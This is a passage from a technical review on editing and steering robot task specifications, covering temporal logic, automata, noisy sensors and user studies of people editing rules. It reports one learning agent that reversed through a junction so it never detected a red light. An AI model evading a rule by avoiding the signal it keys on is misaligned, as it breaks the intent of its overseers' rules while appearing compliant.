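In the basic version, a prohibition also can't depend on progress through the task. With a rule such as "keep away from the stove while carrying the paper bag", each skill's behavior would have to depend on whether the robot has picked up the bag. Araki and colleagues describe a workaround that also trains the skills on an automaton for the safety rules, but it has to be in place before the skills are learned.

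### Checking whether an old skill is safe for a new task

LTL-Transfer handles prohibitions by recording what each skill avoids on the way to its goal. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a grid world that has learned to collect an axe and, separately, to collect wood. The robot can combine these skills if its new task is to collect an axe and then wood. But if the task also forbids touching wood before the axe, combining them is unsafe, because the robot's learned route to the axe may cross a square with wood.

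The algorithm describes each skill by a condition e₁ that holds while the skill runs and a condition e₂ that is true when it finishes. It runs a learned policy repeatedly from every square and counts the outcomes to find out how the policy ends and the probability that the skill will achieve e₂ from each square.

For a new formula, software builds the automaton and looks for a skill that fits each transition. Let e_stay be the condition the new task requires while the robot waits for the next stage, and e_go the condition that moves it there. The stricter of two matching tests is

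¬sat(e₁ ∧ ¬e_stay) ∧ ¬sat(e₂ ∧ ¬e_go)

where sat means that at least one combination of true and false propositions satisfies the expression. The first half rules out skills that could break the waiting condition, and the second half rules out skills that could finish in the wrong way. A looser test accepts skills that may finish in a different way, provided that they can't lead to a permanent failure.

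The algorithm deletes every transition without a matching skill, then looks for a remaining path to the goal. At each stage it runs the skill most likely to succeed. If that skill makes no progress, it tries the next one, and if none is left it stops.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four grid maps of 19 by 19 squares, using 500 new formulas in five sets of 100. The sets differed in how they ordered their subtasks. The robot succeeded almost every time when it could still recover from visiting things in the wrong order. It succeeded less often when the order was strict, meaning that touching b before a ruins the task. It solved more tasks with the looser test than with the stricter one.

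LTL2Action, a neural network that reads the formula directly, ruined tasks about as often as random actions did. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues trained it on the same 50 formulas, and they acknowledge that such networks normally train on far more. Still, the result shows that a robot can have a correct formula and violate it.

They also tried LTL-Transfer on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household divided into 25 squares. In simulation, they trained on two tasks, visiting desk A only after collecting the book and visiting desk B only after collecting the juice. From these, the robot could do eight new tasks, delivering the book and the juice in either order to either desk. Liu and colleagues report that Spot completed tasks of this kind, but they list expected outcomes for each task instead of success counts.

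In two further tasks the robot aborted, as intended. One required the book, desk A, the juice and desk B in strict order. The robot had learned to fetch the book while avoiding desk A, but not while also avoiding the juice, so no skill passed the test. Logical value iteration would have planned a route around the juice, because it has a model of how the robot moves. LTL-Transfer has no model, so it can only use a learned skill or abort. For someone who has just changed the task, aborting is still much better than breaking the new rule.

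### Training one network for many formulas

DeepLTL trains a network to follow a sequence of instructions, without needing a stored set of skills or a model of motion. Each instruction lists conditions to reach and conditions to avoid. The banana-first lunchbox task would have four instructions: reach the banana, reach the box, reach the sandwich or the burger, and reach the box again, avoiding obstacles throughout.

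During training, the network receives a random sequence in each episode. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence. If it meets a forbidden condition, it gets −1 and the episode ends. The sequences start short and simple and become harder as the network improves. Jackermeier and Abate trained the network for 15 million steps in each of three simulated environments, which include a letter grid and a walled area where a wheeled robot drives between coloured zones.

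Given a new formula, software builds an automaton and lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula. The network estimates how well it could carry out each sequence from the robot's current position, and the robot follows the best one. The automaton can also represent tasks without an end, so the robot can patrol between two zones indefinitely. The lunchbox table cannot express such a task.

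The network handled tasks longer than those it had trained on. In the letter grid, it trained on sequences of at most three steps, but the robot completed 98% of tasks with 12 letters to visit in order. It also completed 95% of tasks with six steps, each with something to avoid.

DeepLTL did less well on a task designed so that the choice of route affected safety. The robot had to reach a green or a yellow zone without first entering a blue one, and then visit a magenta one, on a map where green was the riskier choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs, while GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that ignores forbidden zones when it chooses a route, succeeded in 9.2%. Accounting for forbidden zones when planning therefore helps a great deal, but about a fifth of runs still failed even though the formula was correct. Unlike LTL-Transfer, DeepLTL has no test that makes it decline a task it can't do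 safely.

Later work suggests that DeepLTL's success depends heavily on the setting. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) compares it with a newer method, GenZ-LTL, on four formulas in the coloured-zone environment. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of runs and broke the rules in 4%, while DeepLTL succeeded in 9% and broke them in 23%. DeepLTL had succeeded at least 90% of the time on each of six formulas in Jackermeier and Abate's main coloured-zone tests, which did not include the safety task above. The large gap between the two methods probably reflects harder conditions as well as a better method.

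DeepLTL gives its network a plain set of acceptable combinations of propositions. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) instead gives the network a logical expression built from each transition of the automaton, such as "sandwich or burger, and no obstacle", which is much closer to the rule a person would write. The network still has to learn how to act on that rule, so it still cannot follow a formula with a proposition that was absent from training.

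## When the robot cannot carry out a valid edit

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of manipulation tasks with many steps, points out that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe actions or to contact errors that the robot cannot undo. The lunchbox trials largely avoided this problem because the arm had a pre-programmed grasp that worked for every item in any order. When a robot has learned its movements from demonstrations, a new order of steps may require a movement that doesn't fit what came before.

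*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has learned to put a can in a bin and a mug on a shelf. A user wants the can on the shelf instead. The robot can pick up cans and it can reach the shelf, so the edited rules allow it to do one after the other. But it grasps the can from above, and the shelf doesn't leave enough room above the can for the robot's hand. The rules contain nothing about grips, so nobody could find this problem by reading them.

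Pan and colleagues describe the gap with a formula for the probability of a trajectory τ (a full sequence of observations and actions) given a preference φ:

p(τ | φ) ∝ p_D(τ) · Σ over z of p_D(z | τ) · p(z | φ)

Here z is a path through the symbolic model. The first factor is the probability that the original policy would produce the trajectory τ. The second, p_D(z | τ), describes how movements correspond to symbolic paths in the demonstrations, and p(z | φ) gives higher probability to paths that satisfy the preference. An ordinary edit to the rules changes only p(z | φ) and includes no check of which of the robot's movements suit the new path.

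The formula assumes that the symbolic path alone determines whether the robot has satisfied the preference. A preference such as "move gently" therefore has no effect unless some symbol distinguishes gentle movements from rough ones.

### From a preference to a movement

ReStruct, a system by Pan and colleagues, tries to close this gap without retraining. It builds on the group's earlier system, ENAP, which uses clusters of similar observations as symbols and a neural network to correct the stored action for each transition. The user states a preference in ordinary words. A vision-language model translates it into a temporal logic formula, which standard software converts into an automaton.

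ReStruct then combines this preference automaton with the automaton learned from demonstrations. The result is a synchronous product, in which both automata read the same symbols and move at the same time:

δ((q, s), σ) = (δ_learned(q, σ), δ_preference(s, σ))

Here q is a stage of the learned automaton, s is a stage of the preference automaton and σ is the current symbol. The product pairs q with s, much as the lunchbox planner paired squares with stages. Suppose that after a grasp the learned automaton allows either "bin" or "shelf", and both finish the task. The preference automaton for "on the shelf, never in the bin" moves to satisfied on "shelf" and to violated on "bin". The sequence "grasp, bin" therefore ends in the pair (finished, violated), which the product rejects, leaving only "grasp, shelf".

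A product can only remove paths, so ReStruct cannot send the can to the shelf unless the learned automaton already has a path from grasping to the shelf. By contrast, the banana-first edit redirected entries in the lunchbox table, which created a path that the original table lacked.

ReStruct then finds movements that suit the remaining paths. It keeps a random 2% to 10% of the demonstrations and replays each one's symbols through the product, discarding any demonstration that gets stuck or ends in an unaccepted pair. The actions from the other demonstrations become the new list of options for each transition they used, and ReStruct deletes any transition that none of them used.

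Pan and colleagues don't work through the can example in this much detail, but the replay rule suggests how it could succeed. The can demonstrations end at the bin, so ReStruct discards them. If the learned automaton uses the same symbol for grasping a can and grasping a mug, ReStruct keeps the mug demonstrations. The options for grasping then include only grips that someone used to carry an object to the shelf.

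During operation, the controller turns this list into one movement:

1. It takes a weighted average of the actions in the list, with weights that depend on the current observation.
2. It adds a correction, which depends on how the current observation differs from the centre of its cluster.
3. It limits the result to the range of the listed actions. If the listed tilts of the gripper run from 70 to 90 degrees and the network outputs 40, the arm gets 70.

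The controller's weights stay frozen. ENAP stored a single action for each transition, so its correction network saw few different inputs during training, and an edit could give it an unfamiliar one. Pan and colleagues introduced the lists partly to make the network less sensitive to such changes.

### How well the steered robots did

Pan and colleagues counted a run as a success under the preference only if the robot completed the task the way the user asked. ReStruct averaged 70.9% over five preferences in simulation and 92.5% on a real Kinova arm. They compared it with π₀.₅, which was trained on the same demonstrations and given the preference in its prompt. π₀.₅ averaged about 34% on the same five simulated preferences.

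Much of this difference came from runs in which π₀.₅ completed the task without satisfying the preference. It completed the simulated tasks in some form in about 56% of runs. In one real task, the arm had to carry a teapot past a power strip, and the preference concerned the route. π₀.₅ delivered the teapot in 81.2% of trials but satisfied the preference in only 18.8%. ReStruct did both in all 32 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%.

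ReStruct's simulated average combines very different results. ReStruct averaged 90.1% over the three preferences for stacking cubes and inserting a peg, but 42.2% over the two for pushing a T-shaped block to two targets in a chosen order. The unsteered policy completed the pushing task in only 46.9% of runs, so most of the difficulty there is unrelated to the preference.

To measure the replay step's contribution, Pan and colleagues removed it and kept the edited automaton. They also tested a version that replaced each list with a single average action and left out the range limit. The table shows success under one preference per task, over 64 trials.

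| Task | ReStruct | Without replay | With one average action | π₀.₅ with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 98.4% | 14.1% | 26.6% | 37.5% |
| Insert a peg | 95.3% | 64.1% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Push a block to two targets | 50.0% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 26.6% |

Without replay, each transition keeps actions from demonstrations that violate the preference. As a result, in the stacking task, the robot completed a stack of any kind, whether or not it followed the preference, in only 35.9% of runs, compared with 95.3% for the unsteered policy. On two of the three tasks, editing the rules without updating the actions worked less well than typing the preference into π₀.₅'s prompt.

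Replay also depends on how many demonstrations the system has stored. When Pan and colleagues built the automaton from 10 demonstrations instead of 50, success under the stacking preference fell from 98.4% to 79.7%. Halving the controller's training data reduced it to 84.4%. Either reduction lowered both preference-following and task completion by at least nine percentage points on all three tasks, so the roles of the automaton and controller are less distinct than Pan and colleagues suggest. They interpret the tests as evidence that the automaton mainly determines whether the robot follows the preference, while the controller's training mainly determines whether it completes the task.

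In another test, the robot had to perform five skills, such as switching on a light and moving a slider, in a requested order. Pan and colleagues extracted the automaton from FLOWER, the vision-language-action model they also used with ENAP. Across four requested orders, ReStruct completed the full sequence in 76.6% to 93.8% of runs. FLOWER itself completed it in 39.1% to 60.9%, and a version with extra training on the requested order did so in 51.6% to 87.5%. ReStruct did better than the version with extra training on every order, although the smallest difference was only three runs out of 64.

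### What ReStruct can and cannot steer

Pan and colleagues limit ReStruct to preferred trajectories that the robot has seen in its demonstrations, either whole or as parts in different combinations. For example, they trained a robot to sort coloured cans into bowls of the same colour, then asked it to put cans into bowls of other colours. It succeeded in all 32 trials of one such preference. ReStruct does not teach skills that nobody demonstrated, so it could not have helped in Abbas and Seraj's stacking task, where the arm was not accurate enough to place a third cube.

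It isn't clear how replay supplies the movements for a new combination. The published rule keeps or discards each demonstration as a whole, so it keeps a demonstration of a red can going into a red bowl only if the symbols are too coarse to distinguish it from the requested combination. Finer symbols express the preference better, but fewer demonstrations then satisfy it.

Even when replay finds suitable actions, the frozen network may steer the arm back towards its old behaviour. The actions now come from demonstrations of the preferred behaviour, but the network learned its corrections from all the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues think this conflict does the most harm in tasks with complicated physical dynamics. Under one of the pushing preferences, the robot completed the task in 43.8% of runs but followed the preference in only 34.4%.

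The ReStruct paper lists two other limits. The method works only with policies in ENAP's form, and converting another policy into that form reduces its performance somewhat. It also depends on the vision-language model to write the right formula. If the formula is wrong, replay selects movements that suit the wrong task.

### When the robot misreads the world

A suitable movement doesn't help if the robot performs it at the wrong stage. The lunchbox task requires four correct detections: a pickup, a drop, another pickup and another drop. Suppose, for illustration, that each detection is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four are then right in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of runs, so about one run in five contains an error even if the table is perfect and the arm never drops anything by accident. Araki and colleagues tracked objects with motion capture, which is probably far more accurate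 than a household robot's camera.

This calculation leaves out false alarms between those four events. If the robot checks a sensor 30 times in a run and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of runs contain at least one.

The effect of a misreading depends on the table. If the robot wrongly detects a drop, it moves to S2 and goes to fetch the banana with the sandwich still in its hand. If it wrongly detects an obstacle, it enters the trap, so a shadow mistaken for an obstacle can end the task. Kim and colleagues warn that early misreadings may have no visible effect until a later step. Someone who sees the robot fumble the banana might therefore edit the banana's row, even though the misreading happened at the box.

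Even a very accurate sensor can be unreliable about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, calculate this for an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the robot visited every square once, it would expect 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false alarms. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is therefore

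1.98 / (1.98 + 1.06) ≈ 65%

For a single sandwich on the lunchbox grid's 126 squares, the same calculation gives 44%, so a robot relying only on that sensor would be wrong more than half the time when it advanced to the next stage.

### Keeping track of an uncertain stage

A robot can keep a probability for each stage instead of committing to one. After the coffee reading, it would assign about 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "start". *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of tracking the stage in reward machines, the automata that supply a reward during training. The agents received true rewards while they learned, but were never reliably told which propositions were true.

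| How the agent tracks its stage | Mining gold | Driving past a traffic light | Cleaning a kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the most likely reading as true | Digs up worthless pyrite and leaves | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Cleans the kitchen |
| Updates probabilities as if each reading were independent | Digs repeatedly in the same place | Waits for green | Stays outside the kitchen |
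| Estimates the stage from the whole history | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Cleans the kitchen |

The driving agent had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the light when it reversed into the junction. The light was red less than half the time, so the most likely interpretation was always that the agent had broken no rule. Correcting the red-light entry in the table, as Araki and colleagues did, would not help, because that entry takes effect only when the robot detects a red light, and this agent avoided detecting one by reversing.

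Keeping probabilities solved the driving problem but created another. Suppose the miner believes that a square has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats every dig as a fresh chance, it estimates its probability of having gold after k digs as 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. But the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so the true probability stays at 30% however many times it digs. In the kitchen, each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The agent made the same mistake while it waited outside, until it was almost certain that somebody had done all the chores.

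An earlier workshop paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), found the same repeated digging. It also found that accepting any reading above a threshold worked well while errors were small, but failed as soon as one error was large enough to cross it.

The most reliable method in Li and colleagues' tests was a neural network trained to estimate the stage from everything the agent had observed. In each of the three image- and sensor-based environments, it learned from 2,000 attempts labelled with the true stages. Its drawback for editing is that it estimates the stages of one particular automaton. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the task and may lack data on rare transitions. After an edit, the network would have to be retrained, although the old recordings could be relabelled with the new stages if they include the true propositions. The other two methods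 can use an edited automaton immediately because they interpret the propositions separately from the rules.

A more recent method, *RM-VLM* (2026), adds knowledge about which propositions can be true together and which must become true before others. In the lunchbox task, for example, a robot could give little weight to a detected drop if it had probably not picked anything up. Such facts describe the world rather than one order of steps, so many should remain valid after an edit.

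### Learning rules from unreliable readings

Misreadings also affect the rules if the robot is learning them from its own attempts. The method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues searches for the smallest automaton that fits every record, so a single false detection can force it to add a rule that corresponds to nothing real. Parac and colleagues adapted the method for noisy sensors by drawing ten plausible clean records from each noisy one and giving each a penalty. Their version then searches for the automaton with the lowest total of its length plus the penalties for the records it doesn't fit. It can therefore ignore an unlikely record instead of adding a rule for it.

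In the office tasks, the original method worked well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. The new version performed about as well as a correct handmade automaton in most tests, but did worse on long tasks. When sensor readings were right 80% of the time, agents did well at visiting up to three places in order, less well with four and far worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free records become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. Five independent readings, each with an 80% chance of being right, would all be right only about a third of the time.

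Parac and colleagues also tested detectors they had trained on examples. They scored each one with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed detections and false alarms. The coffee detector averaged 0.94, but the detector for decorations, which the agent must not step on, averaged only 0.59. Neither the learned automaton nor the handmade one reached the best possible performance with these detectors.

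When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned automaton did better than the correct one. The correct automaton lets the agent go straight from the start to the goal if it detects coffee and the office at the same moment. With two noisy sensors, this gave every step a small chance of a false finish, and those chances added up until the attempt ended too early. They added up more slowly in the learned automaton. An editor who changed the learned automaton to match the intended rules might therefore make the agent perform worse, and should first test both versions with the robot's real sensors.

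### Splitting a symbol in two

Some edits fail earlier, because the symbolic model has no symbol for what the user wants, as with the ripe banana. The editor can fix this by splitting an existing symbol. The editor first copies the banana column, so that "ripe banana" and "unripe banana" have identical entries and the task stays the same. This increases the table from 216 numbers to 252. The editor then makes the unripe entry in S2 lead back to S2, so that only a ripe banana advances the task.

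ReStruct can do much of this automatically. The vision-language model checks sample images from each cluster to see whether the preference requires handling some of them differently. If so, it divides the images into smaller groups. For example, "pick" becomes "pick red" and "pick blue". ReStruct replaces every transition that used the old symbol with one for each new symbol, all leading to the same stage as before. The replay step then sorts the stored actions among these new transitions.

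Pan and colleagues split a symbol for the peg and teapot tasks. The peg has an orange end and a white end, and the unsteered policy could insert either. The demonstrations already included both choices, so the robot had to distinguish the two ends but did not have to learn a new movement. The cube-stacking and block-pushing preferences worked with the original symbols.

A split can only use differences that the robot can observe. Images may show whether a banana is ripe, but not whether a closed can is full. In another of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to lift a cone off a blue block and put it on a green one. The cones looked identical, so telling them apart required remembering where each one was. The automaton's stages provide that memory. Pan and colleagues used the original symbols for this task, and the robot followed the two preferences in 100% and 78.1% of trials.

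Each split also makes detection harder. If the robot recognises a pickup 95% of the time and then identifies the colour correctly 95% of the time, it gets both right only about 90% of the time. Because the new symbols divide the same demonstrations between them, the robot may have only one or two stored movements to choose from for a rare case.

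## Whether people can read and edit these models

Araki and colleagues made all the edits to the tables for the lunchbox, cabinet and driving tasks themselves. They had designed the tasks and knew what each stage was for, so their experiments don't show whether anyone else could find the right entry to change.

Few researchers in this area have tested their models on other people. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social science to support the claim, but none had asked anyone other than its authors to interpret a specification.

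### Checking what a formula allows

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, which uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Each participant saw a map of a capture-the-flag game. The blue team had to bring a flag back to its home area without running into any red opponents, who never moved. The map appeared next to a specification in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with numerical limits and time windows.

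Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win the game. They could call the specification valid, invalid because some of the plans would lose, or invalid because no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 of the 60 cases. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

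Participants tended to accept specifications, so they usually judged the valid ones correctly and the ones that allowed a loss incorrectly. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Such a plan shows only that the blue team can win, but participants had been asked whether it always would.

The lunchbox formula has a gap of this kind. It requires two drops into the box without specifying what goes in each time. The obvious plan packs both items, but a robot could also satisfy the formula without packing the sandwich. It could pick up the sandwich, put it down on the table, pack the banana, take the banana out and pack it again. A planner that looks for the quickest route is unlikely to do this, so the gap might never show up in a test.

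Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On average, they were less than a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants with greater familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

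Unfamiliar symbols can't explain all of this, because the English text contained none. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format, length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference to their accuracy. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols. By a similar count, the lunchbox formula has 17, although it is more deeply nested.

This experiment tested validation, which means judging all the plans a specification allows. Participants did not edit anything, and none of the three formats was an automaton. Reading one entry of the lunchbox table is much easier, for example to find which stage follows when the robot picks up the banana in S2. People would probably do far better than 45% on questions like that.

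Checking an edit for side effects is closer to the participants' task, because the editor has to look for a route through the table that leads to a bad outcome. The banana-first edit leaves such a route if the editor forgets to change S2.

### Common misreadings

The earlier studies that Siu and colleagues summarise tested only people with some training in formal methods. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer gave students specifications in Z, a formal language for describing software. The students were better at recognising the notation than at working out what followed from it. They interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79%, and incomplete operations 63%.

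Vinter and colleagues found that even computer scientists trained in Z sometimes reasoned as they would in ordinary language instead of using logic. For example, they treated a rule as relevant because it used the same words as the case they were considering. When a specification mentioned real things, people also tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the rule.

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues studied how students and researchers understood linear temporal logic, the kind used for the lunchbox formula. People misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and they sometimes omitted or accidentally added "eventually" or "always". They generally did well when translating formulas into English but made many more mistakes when translating English into formulas. This matters because people who edit formulas have to write them as well as read them.

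"Until" illustrates the difficulty. In standard temporal logic, "¬door U key" keeps the robot out of the doorway until it has the key, but also requires it to get the key at some point. In everyday English, "don't go in until you have the key" doesn't require anyone to get it. Someone who added this formula only to say when the robot may enter would therefore also, unintentionally, require it to get the key.

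Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a particular trajectory satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, perhaps because the participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. People again found violations harder to recognise. In one of the three rounds that included this task, they were not right significantly more often than wrong about trajectories that violated the formula.

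### Editing a teammate's decision tree

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let people edit a learned policy and then work alongside it. Their 50 participants each played with an AI agent in a version of Overcooked-AI, a computer game in which two cooks make and deliver as many soups as they can in 200 time steps.

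Most of the agents used a decision tree learned by trial and reward. The tree tested true-or-false features, such as what each cook was holding, and then chose a whole action, such as fetching an onion. Small trees were hard to train, so Paleja and colleagues started with 256 leaves (end points where the tree chooses an action) and removed the branches the agent could never reach. This left two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other without changing what the agents did.

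Participants played four rounds in each kitchen. Ten people were in each of these groups:

| Group | Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human editing | Decision tree | The participant viewed and edited the tree |
| AI adaptation | Decision tree | The agent trained for five minutes, then the participant viewed the tree |
| Visible tree | Same starting tree, never changed | The participant viewed the tree |
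| Hidden tree | Same starting tree, never changed | A pause |
| Neural network | Network trained with many different partners, never changed | A pause |

The editors could add or remove tests, choose other features and actions, and change the probability of each action. They could expand the tree to at most 16 leaves and had no time limit.

In the first kitchen, Forced Coordination, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass items to each other. The neural network group had significantly higher best scores than every other group, and editing gave no significant advantage over an unchanged tree. In the second, Optional Collaboration, each cook could work alone, but a soup with both onions and tomatoes earned 50 points instead of 30. The editing group did significantly better than both groups with an unchanged tree. The neural network group again had the best results, but its lead over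 the editing group was not significant.

Seeing the tree without being able to edit it gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen, though with only ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest one. Being able to edit the tree did make a difference in the second kitchen.

The neural network was also considerably better than the tree before anyone edited the trees. When Paleja and colleagues tested both kinds of agent with simulated partners, the network scored 403 in the first kitchen, compared with 315 for the tree, and 295 in the second, compared with 171. The study therefore can't show how editing compares with a neural network of equal skill. In the third and fourth rounds in the first kitchen, however, several editors beat the neural network group's best score.

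No group scored close to a simple strategy that Paleja and colleagues wrote by hand for the second kitchen. Two programmed cooks scored 408 when they shared ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because both cooks in those trials were programs, but a programmer could still directly specify more cooperation than the teams reached through training or editing.

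The benefits of editing varied between people. In the second kitchen, participants who knew more about decision trees improved more from round to round, whereas experience with video games made no significant difference. Usability ratings averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some participants rated the system above 75 and others below 35. All the participants were aged 18 to 32, and most were engineering students, so people without a technical background might find the editor even harder to use.

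In the first kitchen, the editing group's scores fell after the first round and rose again in the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this to how human teams often get worse before they learn to work together. A simpler possibility is that people's first edits made the agent worse.

Araki and colleagues had described such trees as interpretable but hard to manipulate. The gains in the second kitchen are some evidence that they are not hard to manipulate, although that kitchen's tree had only three leaves when people began editing it.

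### Debugging a learned program

A program with loops can express repeated behaviour that a simple decision tree cannot. LEAPS, a system from 2021, learns such programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. A loop might keep Karel moving while the path ahead is clear. The system's developers asked people with basic programming knowledge to improve three programs that performed their tasks imperfectly. Participants could change up to three statements in one version of the test and up to five in the other.

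| Task | Original reward | After up to 3 edits | After up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add markers where there are some already | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The developers report average improvements of 97% with three edits and 125% with five, but much of this comes from the corner task because its initial reward was so low. The average reward across the three tasks, out of a maximum of 1, still rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, which is a large gain for so few edits.

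Probably only three people took part, since the acknowledgements thank three participants by name. The editing screen also helped them a lot by playing animations of the current program, reporting errors in the code, and displaying the new reward next to the original and the best so far. A participant could therefore make progress by trying changes and keeping those that raised the reward, without fully understanding the program.

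This works only if someone has already turned the goal into a score. A person correcting the driving table would need a score that counted how often red lights were run, because one that counted only completed journeys might reward running them.

### Editing the rules of a predictor

Two studies in *Editable XAI* (explainable AI), by Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), looked more closely at how people edit rules. The studies used prediction systems rather than robots. Each system used four or five attributes, such as age or living area, to predict whether a person had a high income, a house was expensive or a patient had heart disease. A decision tree explained each system's predictions. When someone edited the tree, the software converted it back into a neural network, so the edit also changed the predictions.

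In the first study, 14 students wrote and revised rules while thinking aloud. Most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the suggested rules were more accurate. They often struggled to choose thresholds. One participant wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure was before deciding where to split the patients. Repeated small changes often failed to raise accuracy enough, and some participants eventually started again with new rules.

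Thresholds cause less trouble in the lunchbox table, where most entries are one stage or another. The grounding also uses thresholds, but a method like Holtz and colleagues' transition repair could use a solver to set them.

The second study had 43 participants. Chen and colleagues trained each AI on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule based on another part, so that the person and the AI would disagree. One group could only read the AI's rules, and another could edit them. A third group used CoExplain, an editor that could also suggest better thresholds or a different arrangement of the tree.

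| Measure | Read only | Editing | Editing with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant predicts the AI's answer: income | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Participant predicts the AI's answer: house price | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Participant predicts the AI's answer: heart disease | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| AI's accuracy on data like its training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data like the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
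| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The first three rows give results without the rules on screen. People in both editing groups were much better at predicting the AI. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people's well-known tendency to remember material better when they produce it themselves. But the editors had also changed the AI to follow their own reasoning, which would make it easier for them to predict even if they had learned nothing about the original system. A colleague who inherited the edited rules wouldn't have that advantage.

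Editing without suggestions lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 percentage points. Participants were adapting the AI to a different guideline, so the drop isn't necessarily a failure. A similar drop after correcting a robot policy would be a serious problem, because a correction has to preserve the rest of the task. The editors could predict their system's behavior well, so people can understand a model and still make harmful edits to it.

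The suggestions recovered about half of the lost accuracy and halved the editing time. Participants accepted roughly 90% of them. Most said the suggestions fitted their own rules, but one accepted a complete rearrangement because she assumed the AI's tree would be better than hers. The high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the suggestions were right, because people in the capture-the-flag experiment readily approved faulty specifications.

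Chen and colleagues also compared editing with giving the AI more examples. On the heart disease task, the AI needed 148 patient labels to match the average result of CoExplain users. They estimate that a person would take about 16 minutes to provide these labels, nearly five times as long as the average editing session. The labels came from the guideline rule itself, so they contained none of the mistakes a person would make.

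These systems judge each case separately, so a wrong prediction about one house doesn't affect the next. A robot's mistake, however, changes the situation it then faces, so someone editing its rules has to think through the consequences over several steps. The prediction studies did not test whether people can do this.

### What makes editing easier

People could improve small models with a little practice. The Overcooked trees began with two or three leaves, and Chen and colleagues limited their trees to 16. The lunchbox table has 36 stage-proposition pairs, but it is probably manageable too, because most of them leave the stage unchanged or lead to the trap. The learned dungeon table, with its long accidental sequence of keys and doors, would be a much harder test. Even a small model can be hard to check, as the capture-the-flag specifications were, though many of them would fit on one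 or two lines.

The choice of features largely determines how small a model can be. Paleja and colleagues gave their agent whole actions such as "get an onion" instead of single steps, which kept the trees short and gave each leaf an obvious meaning. Several capture-the-flag participants said it was important to see what the symbols meant.

Familiar names can also mislead readers, as the work on Z found. For example, the cabinet edit would make the "needs key" label wrong. One safeguard would be to show the events that lead into and out of a stage next to its name.

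In all the editing studies, people could see the effect of a change soon after making it. The LEAPS screen displayed a new reward, the Overcooked players started another round, and the first group in Chen and colleagues' research had an accuracy indicator. None of these studies included a group that edited without such feedback, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from it. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting a specification with examples of the behaviour it allows. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, because choosing might make them less likely to approve whatever they are shown.

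*Little Tricky Logic* points out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, no counterexample will reveal the mistake. For example, if someone who misunderstands "until" writes both a robot's rules and its tests, the robot will pass every test.

Practice probably helps, but short lessons may not be enough. In Vinter's work on Z, years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's validation of robot behaviour with active learning, a standard teaching method. The title of their paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, suggests that this did not solve the problem.

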